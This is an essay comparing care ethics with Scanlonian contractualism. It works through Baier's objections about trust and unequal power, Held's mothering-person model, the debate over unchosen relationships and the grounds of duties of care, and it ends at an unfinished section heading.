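# Care Ethics Against Contractualism: Dependence, Unchosen Relationships and the Work of Care

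## What contractualism and care ethics claim

Contractualism is a theory about what makes actions wrong. T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Its central idea is that an act is wrong when the person who does it could not justify it to others. Care ethics is a family of views that grew out of work by the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings in the early 1980s. Care ethicists put meeting the needs of particular people, within relationships, at the centre of morality. Many of them think that theories based on the idea of an agreement overlook people who depend on others to survive and the people who look after them.

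### Scanlon's test

On Scanlon's formula, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives it, an act is wrong if it goes against any set of principles for people's conduct "that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". What the formula rules out depends mostly on the word "reasonably". A person has an objection to a principle that burdens her, but whether she can reasonably reject it also depends on the alternatives. If every other principle would burden somebody else more heavily than this one burdens her, she cannot reasonably reject it.

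Suppose the residents of a block of flats want a rule about noise at night. Thirty of them like to play music late, and one is a nurse who gets up at five. If the rule allows music at any hour, the nurse loses sleep most nights and her health suffers. If it requires quiet after eleven, each of the thirty has to wear headphones. Her objection to the first rule is stronger than anyone's objection to the second, so she can reasonably reject the first and nobody can reasonably reject the second. The number of people who want late music makes no difference, because each can object only on his own behalf and their complaints are not added together.

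Scanlon's own example, retold in Suikkanen's *Contractualism*, is more drastic. During the World Cup final, equipment has fallen on a man's arm in a transmitter room, and the only way to stop the electric shocks he is receiving is to cut the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon would cut it, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer would lose more than fifteen minutes of enjoyment.

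Two features of the test matter for what care ethicists say about it. First, it counts only objections based on what Scanlon calls generic reasons. The nurse objects as anyone who had to sleep before an early shift would, and her particular history with the man upstairs does not count. Second, generic reasons include more than pain and lost comfort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone can also reject a principle because it treats her with disrespect, for instance by assigning burdens according to race.

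Scanlon also does not ask what people actually agree to, and Suikkanen gives two reasons for this. First, people disagree too much about morality for everyone ever to accept the same principles. Second, some self-sacrificing people would accept principles that are very bad for them because those principles help others, and if actual agreement were the test, their acceptance would make it right to treat them badly. The second reason is important for care, since a daughter may give up her job to nurse a parent and insist that she doesn't mind.

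### Three kinds of contract

Critics of "the social contract" often target three different views, and an argument that refutes one may not refute another.

Contractarianism is the view that morality is a bargain for mutual advantage. In 1651, Thomas Hobbes imagined self-interested people without a government who agree to obey a ruler because life without one would be a war of each against all. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Contract Theory*, Hobbes took these people to be roughly equal in power because even the strongest man can be killed in his sleep.

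David Gauthier revived the idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His bargainers start out independent of one another, know exactly what talents and resources they have by luck, and deal with one another because each expects to benefit. Gauthier measures what each bargainer gives up as a share of the most he or she could have gained, and he argues that rational bargainers would choose the deal that keeps the largest share as small as possible.

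Gauthier tries to keep coercion out of the starting point, so nobody may bargain with what they gained by making someone else worse off. His bargainers need not be equally strong, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, a party to this kind of contract must be able to add to what people produce together, or at least to threaten to disrupt it. This condition risks excluding severely disabled people, the global poor and animals.

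John Rawls instead wanted principles of justice for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution, its economy and the forms of family life it permits. He imagined an original position, in which the parties choose these principles from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own sex, class, talents, religion or aims in life. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls describes them as rational and "mutually disinterested", but adds that this does not make them egoists. They may care deeply about other people, but they do not choose principles to do the other parties a favour, much as a guardian does not give away a ward's money to be kind to another guardian's ward.

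The parties in Rawls's original position have exactly equal power because he designed it that way, not because he believed that real people are equally powerful. People who knew they were rich or strong could use that knowledge to extract better terms, and the veil of ignorance stops them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. It is more useful to ask whom the parties represent. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, a persistent critic of Rawls, grants that the parties don't know their own station in life but observes that he models all of them on free and equal moral persons. This raises the question of how the theory accounts for someone who will never be able to live as a free and equal citizen.

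Scanlon does not use Rawls's veil of ignorance. The people who may object to a principle know who they are and how it would affect them. Scanlon's moral agent is moved by a wish to be able to justify herself to others, which she has for its own sake, rather than by the self-interest that Hobbes and, indirectly, Rawls rely on. Acting on this wish makes possible a relation of "mutual recognition", in which people can justify what they do to anyone it affects.

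Power plays no part in this. The strength of an objection depends on the burden the objector would bear, so a person who could never hit back has as good an objection to being hurt as anyone else. Contractualists treat people as equal in moral status, which they trace to the human capacity to weigh reasons and justifications. The criticism that contract theories suit only people of equal strength is therefore much stronger against Gauthier than against Scanlon. These points do not answer criticisms about people who cannot weigh reasons.

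### Gilligan, Noddings and the idea of care

Gilligan was responding to her mentor, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that moral development moves towards more and more universal principles. Girls scored lower than boys on his measure, and in *In a Different Voice* (1982) Gilligan replied that the measure was at fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* retells her most famous illustration, in which Kohlberg's interviewers asked children whether a man named Heinz should steal an overpriced drug to save his sick wife. A boy, "Jake", treats this as something like an arithmetic problem. He reasons that life outweighs property, so Heinz should steal the drug, and that any reasonable person would agree.

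A girl, "Amy", says Heinz shouldn't steal the drug, because he might go to prison and leave no one to look after his wife. She thinks he should talk to the druggist, who she is sure will help once he understands. On Kohlberg's scale this looks like a failure to grasp the problem. Gilligan heard in it a second moral voice, concerned with keeping relationships in repair. MoralEdK12, a site for teachers of moral education, describes the contrast as one between two injunctions, not to treat others unfairly (justice) and not to turn away from someone in need (care).

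Nel Noddings developed the second voice into an ethical theory in *Caring* (1984). She described a relation between a "one-caring" and a "cared-for". The one-caring gives the cared-for her full attention, understands him on his own terms without projecting herself onto him, and sets aside her own aims to act for him. The cared-for has different obligations. Noddings rejected universal principles. She also held at first that we have weaker obligations to distant strangers with whom no such exchange is possible, but she softened this claim after it drew heavy criticism.

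Care ethicists still disagree about what care is. Joan Tronto and Berenice Fisher define it as everything people do to maintain and repair their world, which critics find so broad that it excludes hardly any activity. Diemut Bubeck defines care more narrowly, as meeting, face to face, a need that the other person could not possibly meet alone. By her definition, feeding a baby is care, but cooking for a healthy husband is only a service. Virginia Held treats care as both a kind of work and a value for judging how well people do it. Bubeck's definition is probably the most useful for the dispute with contractualism, because it identifies the cases in which one party is at the other's mercy.

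### What care ethicists have in common

Collins, in *Care Ethics*, sorts this literature into four claims, and her version is more careful than much of what it draws on.

Collins's first claim is that moral deliberation should include sympathy and direct attention to the particulars of the case. Some care ethicists go further and reject principles altogether. Held, for example, suggests that if a child ought to honour his father, the reason lies in the details of that one relationship, and no general "if" clause could capture it. Collins does not go that far. A nurse dividing her time among patients needs something besides sympathy, since she sympathises with all of them. Collins also distinguishes how people should think when they act from what justifies the act. Someone who sees a toddler drowning should jump in, and can work out the justification later.

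The second claim is that relationships that have value to the people in them are models for the rest of morality, deserve protection, and give rise to weighty duties. A man who never visits his lonely mother in the rest home down the road fails in a duty that he does not owe, or owes less strongly, to the other lonely residents. Collins limits the claim to relationships with value to their participants in order to exclude abusive ones. A victim may prize such a relationship, but the harm it does her counts for far more.

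Care ethics also claims that people ought to have caring attitudes as well as act on them. Collins imagines an old man, Frank, whose house needs looking after. His son Sean does it out of long-standing love, and a social worker, Wanda, does it for her wages. Wanda may do the job just as well, but Sean's help has a value to Frank that hers lacks.

The last claim is that people ought to perform caring actions, which are actions intended to serve someone's interests. How strongly they ought to do so depends on how firm the intention is, how likely the action is to succeed, and how far the interest is a real need. Care ethicists can therefore answer the complaint that care is meddling. Good intentions are enough to make an action caring, but its value depends on whether it serves interests that matter, which often include the other person's independence.

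Put this way, care ethics conflicts with contractualism less than the slogans suggest. Scanlon offers a test of what people can justify, and he can accept that a good parent or nurse does not apply it at the bedside. It would be easy to reject a principle that required carers to consult principles constantly. Neither theory is meant to cover all of morality. Collins says explicitly that care ethics covers only important parts of it, and Scanlon restricts his theory to what we owe to each other. The two sides disagree mainly about what comes first. Care ethicists start from one person's need and another person's tie to her, while contractualists start by asking which principles about needs and ties everyone would have to accept.

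### Whether it matters that the voice was a woman's

Gilligan's book also started a long argument about whether women and men reason differently about morality. Walker reviewed 61 studies that used Kohlberg's method and generally found no difference between the sexes in the level they reached. *From ethics of care to psychology of care* reports that where a gap did appear, the men had more education. Gilligan answered that the sexes still differ in what they focus on. Jaffee and Hyde examined this question in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (2000), a meta-analysis of the existing research.

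Jaffee and Hyde found a small difference of d = −.28 for care reasoning, with women scoring higher, and of d = .19 for justice reasoning, with men scoring higher. The figure d is the male average minus the female average, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread (Hyde 2014), so a negative value means that women scored higher. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a woman picked at random would score higher on care than a man picked at random about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. The study features they examined explained 16 per cent of the variation in results for care and 17 per cent for justice. They concluded that the evidence does not strongly support the idea that care reasoning belongs mainly to women and justice reasoning mainly to men.

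*Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (2026) reports that women scored higher than men on both care and fairness in a survey of 348,660 people. This result does not support the idea that men are the natural guardians of justice, but it does not test Gilligan's claim directly, because the questionnaire measures which values people endorse rather than how they reason.

Whether men and women reason differently about morality does not affect the philosophical dispute. Even if they reasoned in exactly the same way, babies would still need feeding, and a theory that left them out would have the same problem. Gilligan herself described the difference as one of theme, not gender, and Collins notes that care ethicists mean their theory to guide everyone. It does matter that women do most of the caring, often to their own detriment, and this would be true even if d were zero.

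The objections that Annette Baier, Held, Kittay and others have brought against contract theories are also distinct, and a reply to one seldom answers the others. The first concerns unequal power. Much of moral life goes on between people with very different amounts of power, and an agreement among equals looks like a poor model for it. The second concerns unchosen ties, since nobody agrees to be someone's daughter. The third is that some people, among them infants and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, cannot take part in giving and demanding justifications, and it is unclear whether a trustee who objects on their behalf makes up for that. The fourth is that a society can treat every dependant decently and still do serious harm to the people who care for them. The fifth concerns motive. A friend who visits the hospital because no one could reasonably reject a principle of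 visiting the sick has done nothing wrong, but the patient may have hoped he would come out of friendship.

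## Baier's objection that morality is not only for equals

Annette Baier, a New Zealand philosopher best known for her work on David Hume, thought moral philosophers had paid too much attention to people who meet as equals. In *The Need for More than Justice*, Baier (1987) observed that some of the most outspoken challengers to the supremacy of justice were women and Black philosophers. This looked odd because women and Black people had only recently won recognition of their equal rights, so philosophers from those groups might have been expected to put justice first. Baier counted herself among the challengers, but she did not want less justice. She thought justice was one virtue among several and might need the others to do the good that everyone credits it with.

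### Where the justice view and the care view differ

Baier draws four contrasts between the justice view, which she associates with Kant, Rawls and Kohlberg, and the care view she finds in Gilligan. One concerns individualism. On the justice view, each person pursues his own good in his own way, while the law enforces contracts and keeps people from interfering with one another. Baier objects that leaving someone very young or very ill alone can amount to neglect. Carse (1991) similarly describes the justice view as treating us first as individuals, who later enter relationships by choice, and the care view as treating us as in relationships from the start. In *Why can't a man be more like a woman* (1994), Rorty recounts a 1990 lecture in which Baier made fun of the idea of a person who springs up fully formed and depends on others only if he chooses to. Two more of her contrasts concern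 the weight the justice view gives to choice and to reason's control over emotion.

The remaining contrast is about equality. Baier argues that moral philosophers since Hobbes and Kant have written mainly about relations between people who are equal in some important respect. When they eventually discuss parents and children, or doctors and patients, they promote the weaker party to a "virtual equality". They treat a child as an adult-to-be, and a dying woman as the continuation of the more capable person she used to be, so that each can hold the rights of an equal.

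Baier grants that this pretence of equality often protects the weak, but she objects that it hides the question of how we should treat people who have more or less power than we do. In *Baier's Hume*, Piper reads her as saying that people who pretend the imbalance doesn't exist often do violence to themselves as well as to others.

A six-year-old who refuses an injection illustrates Baier's objection. His father can reason that the adult his son will become would agree to it. That probably gives the right answer about whether the boy should have the injection, but it doesn't help the father decide whether to hold him down, bribe him or spend half an hour explaining. Those are questions about how to use power over someone, and giving the boy all the rights of an adult-to-be doesn't answer them.

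### Trust between people of unequal power

Baier had already worked out an account of one kind of unequal relationship. She reports that a talk on promising that Scanlon gave in Pittsburgh in April 1984 helped start her thinking about trust. *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) begins by separating trust from reliance. Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits and not on his good will. Trusting someone means depending on her good will, and so accepting that she could do harm while not expecting her to.

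Baier adds that people trust others with particular things. One person lets another look after something he cares about and leaves her some discretion about how to do it. Even a child posting a letter has some discretion. If the mailbox is sealed, his parents trust him to bring the letter home rather than leave it on the ledge. But discretion has limits. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting has exceeded the discretion the parents gave him, even if he meant well.

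This discretion makes trust both useful and dangerous. A patient needs his surgeon largely because he doesn't know what should be done, so he can't give her exact instructions. But if she harms him through carelessness or malice, she may be able to pass it off as an honest mistake, keep his trust and harm him again.

Baier's basic case is the infant and the parent. Only adults can make contracts, and contracts are useful only between people equal enough to hold one another to the terms. A baby can't choose its parents or check what they do. Baier thinks that babies nevertheless start out with some trust, because a newborn that refused milk as if it might be poison would not live long. The parent's duty also doesn't depend on any hope of repayment. A father who learned that he or his daughter would die within ten years would owe her the same care in the meantime. Contracts are at the other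 end of the range of trust. They let wary strangers rely on one another by spelling out what each will do, so the parties take less risk, for the sake of smaller goods.

One can fairly ask whether babies trust at all. Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, explained that she had never meant accepting vulnerability to be a voluntary act or to require imagining betrayal. But she also asked whether even this weaker acceptance was too complex for a newborn. If it is, an infant is better described as dependent than as trusting. Baier would then lose her basic case of trust but keep her point about power, because the baby is at its parents' mercy either way.

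Baier does not treat trust as good in itself. She says a community held together by trust but without justice would be "a group of mutual blackmailers and exploiters". Her test is that a relationship of trust is morally bad to the extent that one party relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew about it. Suppose a husband leaves the children in his wife's care and counts on her fear of poverty to keep her obedient. Once she sees this, she has a reason to look for ways to evade his control. If he counts on her love for the children, he can tell her so without weakening it.

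A reader for the journal objected that Baier's test was still a contract test. Baier answered that contracts spell out services, whereas she asks only that each person's reliance on the other's state of mind could be openly acknowledged, which doesn't assume equal power. She is right about contracts for mutual advantage. But her test is quite close to Scanlon's idea that people should act in ways they could justify to one another, which doesn't assume equal power either.

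### Does a just society depend on loving parents?

Baier's best-known argument against Rawls appears in *What Do Women Want in a Moral Theory?* (1985), an essay that Larrabee later reprinted in a collection on Gilligan's work. With one premise that Baier leaves in the background there, it runs as follows:

1. A theory of justice should explain how a just society could last for more than one generation.
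2. A just society lasts only if its children grow up with a sense of justice, which includes taking promises seriously.
3. Children acquire this sense only if somebody rears them lovingly, and conscientious care without love will not do.
4. Theories like Rawls's oblige nobody to love a child. They could hardly do so, because people have no duty to do what they cannot do, and nobody can love on command.
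5. A decent morality does not depend for its stability on something to which it gives no moral recognition.

Baier concludes that Rawls's theory is incomplete. It takes out a loan, as she puts it, on the natural virtue of parental love.

Rawls accepts that a theory of justice must explain how a just society could last, and Baier praises him for taking the question more seriously than most. The argument is weaker against Scanlon, who has less reason to accept this premise because he offers an account of what makes acts wrong, not a plan for a lasting society.

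Rawls also agrees that moral development starts with love. In *A Theory of Justice* he describes three stages. Small children come to love and trust parents who evidently love them, and they obey before they can judge whether the orders are fair. Older children join schools and teams, and grow attached to people who do their part. Eventually they see that they and the people they care about benefit from institutions that follow the principles of justice, and they become attached to the principles themselves. Rawls introduces the parents' love with the phrase "we may suppose". Baier asks why we may suppose it, since people who comply with every duty on his list might still fail to love their children.

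Baier claims that children need love, and not only steady and attentive care. This is partly an empirical question, and she offers little evidence for her answer. She points to war orphans who grow up without love from anyone and become adults willing to break their word, but war orphans have usually lost a great deal besides love.

The claim that nobody can have a duty to love seems right if it means that nobody can love on demand. Raïd (2005), in *Baier et la critique du libéralisme moral*, notes that it would be senseless to order a bad parent to love his child by a deadline. The law can punish him for failing to care for the child, but it can't make him fond of her. But people have some control over whether love can develop. A father can come home before bedtime, put his phone away and get help if he feels nothing for the baby. Rawls could include duties to do such things without asking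 for the impossible, although they would not guarantee love.

The last premise is the most contestable. A defender of Rawls might say, as Raïd suggests, that the theory takes parental love for granted as a fact of psychology, as it does self-interest. A just society also depends on rain, and nobody thinks a theory of justice has to give rain moral credit. But rain requires no one's effort, while bringing up a child takes years of someone's life and can go well or badly depending on what that person does. It seems wrong to treat that work as a given, like rain. The premise does not show that love must become an obligation, since a theory could recognise it as a virtue or require society to make it easier.

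Rawls eventually came close to granting Baier's point. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he counted raising children as socially necessary labour. He also held that the principles of justice limit what may happen in families without governing their inner life, and that at some point society has to rely on the adults' affection and good will. Twelve years earlier, Baier had accused him of relying on roughly this without acknowledging it. He now acknowledged it, but did not think it counted against his principles.

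### Okin's demand for justice in the family

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), agreed with Baier that Rawls's theory depends on what happens at home, but drew a different conclusion. Rawls's account of moral development assumes that the family is just. Okin pointed out that he never shows this, and that picturing the parties in the original position as heads of families made it easy to overlook quarrels between a husband and a wife. She wanted the principles of justice to apply within the household and change how its members share work and money.

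Okin's criticism affects Baier's argument too, because it suggests that love is not enough. Two parents may adore their son, but if his mother does all the housework and has to ask his father for money, he may learn from people he loves that one person's time counts for less than another's. Okin also rejected a sharp contrast between justice and care. She thought that choosing principles without knowing who one is takes a good deal of empathy, because it requires considering the position of every person one might turn out to be.

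Baier can accept most of this, since she is herself suspicious of a trusting wife's position under a threatening husband. But her remedy is to make justice less central, while Okin wants more of it in the family, where philosophers had not looked for it. Judging by the household I have just described, Okin seems right that a child needs both justice and care.

### Carter on necessary care

Care ethicists now make the argument from upbringing in a broader form. Carter (2025), in *Necessary care, moral practices and the cultivation of competent carers*, applies it to anyone who makes a moral claim on another person, not just to Rawls. A woman who tells her neighbour that he ought to stop burning rubbish assumes that she has the standing to demand this and that he can see her demand as a reason to stop. Neither was born able to make or answer such demands. Carter calls care "necessary" when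 moral life could not go on without it, and argues that it must include whatever turns infants into people with these abilities.

Carter argues that babies need more than food and protection. If the adults in a society looked after babies only because others threatened them with violence, the people making the threats would have grown up in the same way, without learning to value anyone for their own sake. It is hard to see why they would bother to make the threats. Even if they had selfish reasons, such as wanting future workers, the children would not learn to care about others. Carter concludes that carers need emotional maturity, including empathy and some control over their own feelings, and that they need other people around them who have it too.

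This version has an advantage over Baier's because psychologists can study emotional maturity more easily than love. Carter cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which parents who managed their emotions well tended to have children who did so too. The finding fits the argument, but it doesn't establish that the parents' skill causes the children's, since parents also pass on their genes and financial stress. Managing one's emotions also isn't the same as having a sense of justice. Carter also cites an estimate that 363 in every 1,000 people report emotional abuse by their parents. If good moral development were as fragile as the argument suggests, we would expect more moral failure than we see, and plenty of people with cold or cruel parents grow up to be fair and kind.

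Carter considers the reply that Kantians could treat necessary care as one of the burdens of living together and share it out fairly. She answers that they would still picture people as too separate from one another. This answer is less convincing than the rest of her case. Geometry can leave out the care that geometers depend on, but morality guides what parents do, so a moral theory that leaves out upbringing has a real gap. A contractualist can fill it. A child who grows up unloved bears a very heavy burden, so he has a stronger objection to going without affection than almost anyone could have to a principle requiring those who take on a child to try to give him affection or find somebody who will. Under such a principle, a society could owe parents the wider access to psychotherapy that Carter proposes.

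### Equal status without equal power

Contractualists can reply directly to the complaint about virtual equality. Scanlon relies on equality of moral status, so he does not have to pretend that a child is as powerful as her father. Her equal status is the reason his power over her needs justification. Her weakness may even strengthen her objection to a principle that lets fathers do as they please, because it burdens her more than it would burden someone who could leave.

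This answers much of Baier's objection, which she made against a whole tradition eleven years before Scanlon's book appeared. Her objection also assumes something like equal status. If the wife in her example did not matter as much as her husband, it would be hard to say what was wrong with his relying on her fear.

Two problems remain for contractualists. First, they can say that a powerful person must use her discretion in good faith, but they cannot write principles detailed enough to replace that discretion, and much of what matters to the weaker person depends on how she uses it. Second, harm may stay hidden, so a person can have an excellent objection to what someone is doing to him and never find out that he has it. These problems show that even a society with the right principles would need people with the skill and good will to look after those in their power, but they do not show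 that Scanlon's test is false.

### A doctor and a frightened patient

Suppose a sixty-year-old man goes into hospital with chest pains. His surgeon recommends an operation that two in a hundred patients like him do not survive. He is terrified, hardly takes in what she says, and offers to sign anything she gives him.

If the surgeon thinks of consent as a contract between equals, she can read out the risks, hand the patient the form and consider her duty done. Baier's complaint applies here because the surgeon has treated the patient as a cool bargainer when he is too frightened that afternoon to think, and has avoided asking what she owes him in that state. Sharpe (1992) takes Gilligan's work to show that moral competence includes skills in relating to others that moral theorists have neglected. The surgeon needs those skills. She might sit down, ask what frightens him most and come back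 in the evening when his daughter has arrived.

A contractualist need not defend the surgeon who hurries. Patients could reasonably reject a principle that let doctors collect signatures from people too scared to understand what they are signing, because patients could lose control over their own lives, whereas helping them understand would take the doctor perhaps half an hour. They could also reject a principle that required doctors to recite every risk at once, whatever state the patient was in. On this view, doctors have a duty to help a patient understand as much as he needs to decide, in a way he can bear.

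In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier has an answer to the worry that her view is more open to abuse, since a kind surgeon might hide the risk of death from a patient to spare him distress. She imagines a stranger in a library who seizes her from behind, then explains that it was for her own good, to teach her to be careful. The stranger has taken charge of something without being entrusted with it. A surgeon who hides the risk does the same, because the patient entrusted her with the care of his heart, not with the decision whether to risk his life. Baier's test also rules out using his terror to hurry him into signing, since he would stop trusting the surgeon if he found out.

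The two views differ when other patients are waiting. Spending half an hour calming this man may leave a woman down the corridor in pain, and Baier admits that her test covers only two people at a time. Scanlon's method at least gives the surgeon a way to compare their claims, but it helps less with what happens inside the room. A hospital can require a second opinion and a nurse as witness, and patients would have good reason to insist on both. The man must still rely on the surgeon to judge when he is calm enough to hear about the two in a hundred.

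## Relationships nobody chose and why they create duties

Nobody chooses their parents, and most people also have brothers, neighbours and compatriots they never chose. Held (1987), in *Non-contractual Society*, complained that people had come to interpret society in terms of contracts, although many of its most important ties look nothing like contracts.

### Economic man and the mothering person

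Held described a pattern of argument in which theorists begin with people who are independent of one another and either self-interested or indifferent to how others fare, then argue that such people would often find it rational to make contracts with each other. Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* was one of her examples.

Held called the person in these arguments "economic man". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he wants above all to further his own interests, and he makes contracts to do so. Held objected that he represents humanity poorly because he resembles neither children nor the people who look after them, who have mostly been women. She compared his dealings with the relation between a child and a "mothering person", a phrase she chose because a man can do this work too.

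Held made the same comparison in a chapter for Jane Mansbridge's collection *Beyond Self-Interest*, and the blog post *Economic Man and Parenting* (2016) lists the six features she gives there. The relation is largely involuntary, because the child did not choose it and the adult, who may have decided to have a child, cannot simply resign afterwards. It is also largely permanent, and neither party can replace the other, whereas a shopper who can't find one brand of flour can buy another. The relation between mother and child shows that equality need not mean having the same legal rights, and that we don't meet all our obligations by leaving people alone, since a baby left alone dies. Privacy is also different, because each makes constant demands on the other and neither thinks this odd. Finally, the mother has great power over the child, and she tries to use it to make the child responsible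 and independent.

These features count against different views. The involuntary start of these relationships is a problem for anyone who thinks duties come from agreements. The point about leaving people alone, which Baier also made, is a problem for anyone who thinks morality consists of not interfering. The point about power is closer to an ideal than a description, since plenty of parents use their power differently.

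According to *Economic Man and Parenting*, Held doubted that morality should rest on any single kind of relation, and she thought that law, economic life and the family call for different approaches. She proposed the mothering relation at least as a supplement to the picture of individuals striking bargains, but she did not claim that everyone should behave like a mother towards everyone else. In *The Ethics of Care*, Held (2006) describes the society she hoped would result. It would treat the flourishing of children and the growth of caring relations as its most important task, ahead of economic gain.

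She also thinks the contractual picture does harm when people believe it. She cites studies in which economics students cooperated less and were more willing to free ride than other students, and takes this as evidence that learning the model changes people. But less cooperative people may be more likely to choose economics, so the difference alone would not show that learning the model changed them.

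### How far the model extends

Most dealings between adults are very unlike mothering. A woman who buys a train ticket chose to travel, will soon forget the clerk and would have been just as happy with another one. If he tried to foster her growth as a person, she would be annoyed. In some settings the mothering model could do more serious harm. A manager who thinks of his staff as children in his care may start making decisions that belong to them.

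Held gives three answers to this in *The Ethics of Care*. First, she wants to extend the values of mothering to fellow citizens and to people abroad "in less intense but not entirely different forms". We can attend to distant people's needs and try to see things from their side, even though we can't feed or wash them. Second, people who already care about each other in this less intense way can agree to deal with one another as independent contractors for limited purposes, as they do in a market. Third, good mothering aims at the child's independence, so people who stop being indifferent to others need not start bossing them about.

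These answers are reasonable, but they leave much less of the model. Without permanence, dependence and irreplaceability, only concern for other people remains, and we hardly need the example of a mother to see that citizens should have some of that. The comparison is more useful for relations that share several of the six features. Derry, in *The Mother-Child Paradigm and Its Relevance to the Workplace*, applies lessons from parenting to jobs and civic roles. An employee with a mortgage and a sick husband may be unable to leave her job, and her manager can use his power over her either to keep her dependent or to teach her skills that would help her find a better one. Although she is not his child, thinking about how a good parent uses power does help in this case.

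Mann raises a different difficulty in *Towards a Postpatriarchal Family*. She argues that contractual thinking has colonised family relations of all sorts as large numbers of women have gone out to work. If so, the relation that Held offered as an alternative to contract has become more like one. Held can reply that she has two complaints about the contractual model: it describes many relations inaccurately, and it is a bad model to live by. Mann's point weakens the first complaint, but the second could be true even if everyone lived by the model. For example, two friends who meet only because each gets something out of it have a poor sort of friendship, however common such friendships are.

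Critics have also worried that Held idealises mothering. Mothers are sometimes bored, angry or cruel, and many had little choice about taking on the work. Onora O'Neill warned, in a passage Held quotes, that emphasising caring and relationships may help send women back to the nursery and the kitchen. Held answers that care ethicists don't assume families are peaceful. She relies on Sara Ruddick, whose essay "Maternal Thinking" (1980) describes mothers' feelings towards their children as mixed and often hostile. Ruddick finds standards for mothering in its aims, which are to keep a child alive, help her grow and make her someone others can accept. A mother needs humility, for example, but self-effacement is a corrupt form of it. Held adds that people who have brought up children in a quarrelsome family know something about settling disputes with those they can't walk away from.

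This is a good answer to the charge that she idealizes mothers. But it means the relation alone is not the model, because we need standards to pick out the good examples of it. We can use Ruddick's standards to judge when a mother is failing her child, but they are much less help in judging when a family is failing the mother. On that question, Held herself brings in justice and says men and women should share the work equally.

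### Consent and starting from people already related

The complaint that contract theorists ignore unchosen ties combines two claims that need separate answers. The first is that these theorists think duties come from consent. The second is that moral thinking should start from people who are already related, rather than from separate individuals who then decide whether to form ties.

The claim about consent does not apply to Scanlon. Someone who comes across a toddler drowning in a pond has not agreed to rescue anyone. But he can't reasonably reject a principle that requires him to wade in, because the child will die if he walks on and he will only get wet if he helps. Similarly, a man may never have asked for a brother, but whether he has a duty to help him depends on whether he could reasonably reject a principle that requires it. The fact that he did not choose the tie may count for something,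 because an unexpected duty can be harder to bear than one a person has planned for, but it doesn't settle whether he has the duty.

Even Gauthier does not depend on actual consent, since his bargain is hypothetical. His difficulty, again, is with people who have nothing to offer in it. Held cites the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's point that Gauthier's morality covers such people only to the extent that the bargainers happen to care about them. A father with advanced dementia, for example, has nothing left to trade. On this view, what his son owes him depends on whether the son is still fond of him, and Gauthier cannot say that the son ought to be.

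The claim about starting from related people is harder to assess because it has more than one meaning. If it means that everyone begins life inside relationships and could not have survived without them, Scanlon can agree. His theory requires people to have equal moral status, which they can have without ever having been independent. But Held means something stronger. She criticises the political philosopher Brian Barry, who thinks that people may favour their friends, for instance when buying presents, because universal rules allow it. In her view, a particular person's claim can bind us even when it conflicts with the demand that moral judgements apply universally. Scanlon sides with Barry here, because he thinks a father's claim on his son counts for reasons that any father in that position would have.

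Held's example of the son who ought to honour his father does not show that the duty escapes general principles, even if nobody could write down in advance every detail that might matter. Her reason is that this father spent many years helping to bring him up, and that reason can apply to other fathers and sons too. If the man brought up two sons in the same way, it would be strange for only one to owe him honour. If he was kind to one and beat the other, that would explain the difference, but it would explain the same difference just as well in any other family.

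The two sides still disagree about whether the tie itself is the son's reason or matters only because of some principle. The answer depends on why ties create duties at all, and care ethicists disagree among themselves about that.

### Debts for care received

In *Why Do We Owe Duties to Care?*, Chadha-Sridhar (2026) divides answers to that question by whether they trace the duty to something the person who owes it voluntarily did. She counts caring as a duty only when someone who failed to do it would deserve blame.

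The political theorist Daniel Engster borrows from the philosopher Alan Gewirth the idea that anyone who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good. He argues that people show they regard care as good by claiming it from others when they need it, so they would contradict themselves if they refused it to others in the same need. Engster first based this argument on the fact that everyone depends on others, and later on the fact that everyone is vulnerable.

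Chadha-Sridhar replies that a selfish person can be consistent. Such a person may say that he demands care from nobody and so owes it to nobody, or that he will pay for whatever he needs. We may think him a bad man, but he hasn't contradicted himself. Engster could point out that the man cried to be fed as a baby. But the argument needs him to have claimed that anyone in need ought to get care, and a baby crying for milk probably isn't claiming that.

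Baier argues from fairness in *The Commons of the Mind* (1997). She treats care as a joint enterprise that keeps everyone alive and makes their lives go well. A person who takes the benefits and does none of the work is a free rider, like a man who always drinks from the office coffee pot and never fills it. Baier calls this "at best churlish, at worst manifestly unjust".

Chadha-Sridhar raises three objections to the idea that people owe care because they have received it. First, arguments from fairness apply only to people who accept benefits voluntarily, which babies and patients who lack mental capacity do not. Second, some people have nothing to repay, such as a man whose parents paid his nanny or a man who got no care when he needed it. Third, if people owe care in proportion to what they have received, a healthy woman who has hardly ever seen a doctor owes less than a man who has been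 ill all his life. That seems backwards, since she is probably better able to help.

The objection about neglected people seems to me the strongest of these. A woman whose parents ignored her received very little care, yet it would still be wrong for her to walk past a hungry child. The objection about proportion is weaker, because nearly everyone was fed and washed for years, and this large early debt makes later differences look small. It is also a little odd to class Baier with those who trace duties to voluntary acts, since she spent much of her career attacking philosophers for overrating choice. She might say that a person can owe a fair share for benefits he could not have refused. But then she would have to explain why unrequested benefits create debts, since people don't usually owe money for goods that a stranger leaves on their doorstep.

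Treating care as the repayment of a debt has another problem. Held remarks that if parents looked after children only to be looked after in old age, and both knew it, neither would be valuing the other for his or her own sake. A daughter who nurses her mother to repay a debt has misunderstood why her mother got up at night to look after her.

### Need, vulnerability and the person on the spot

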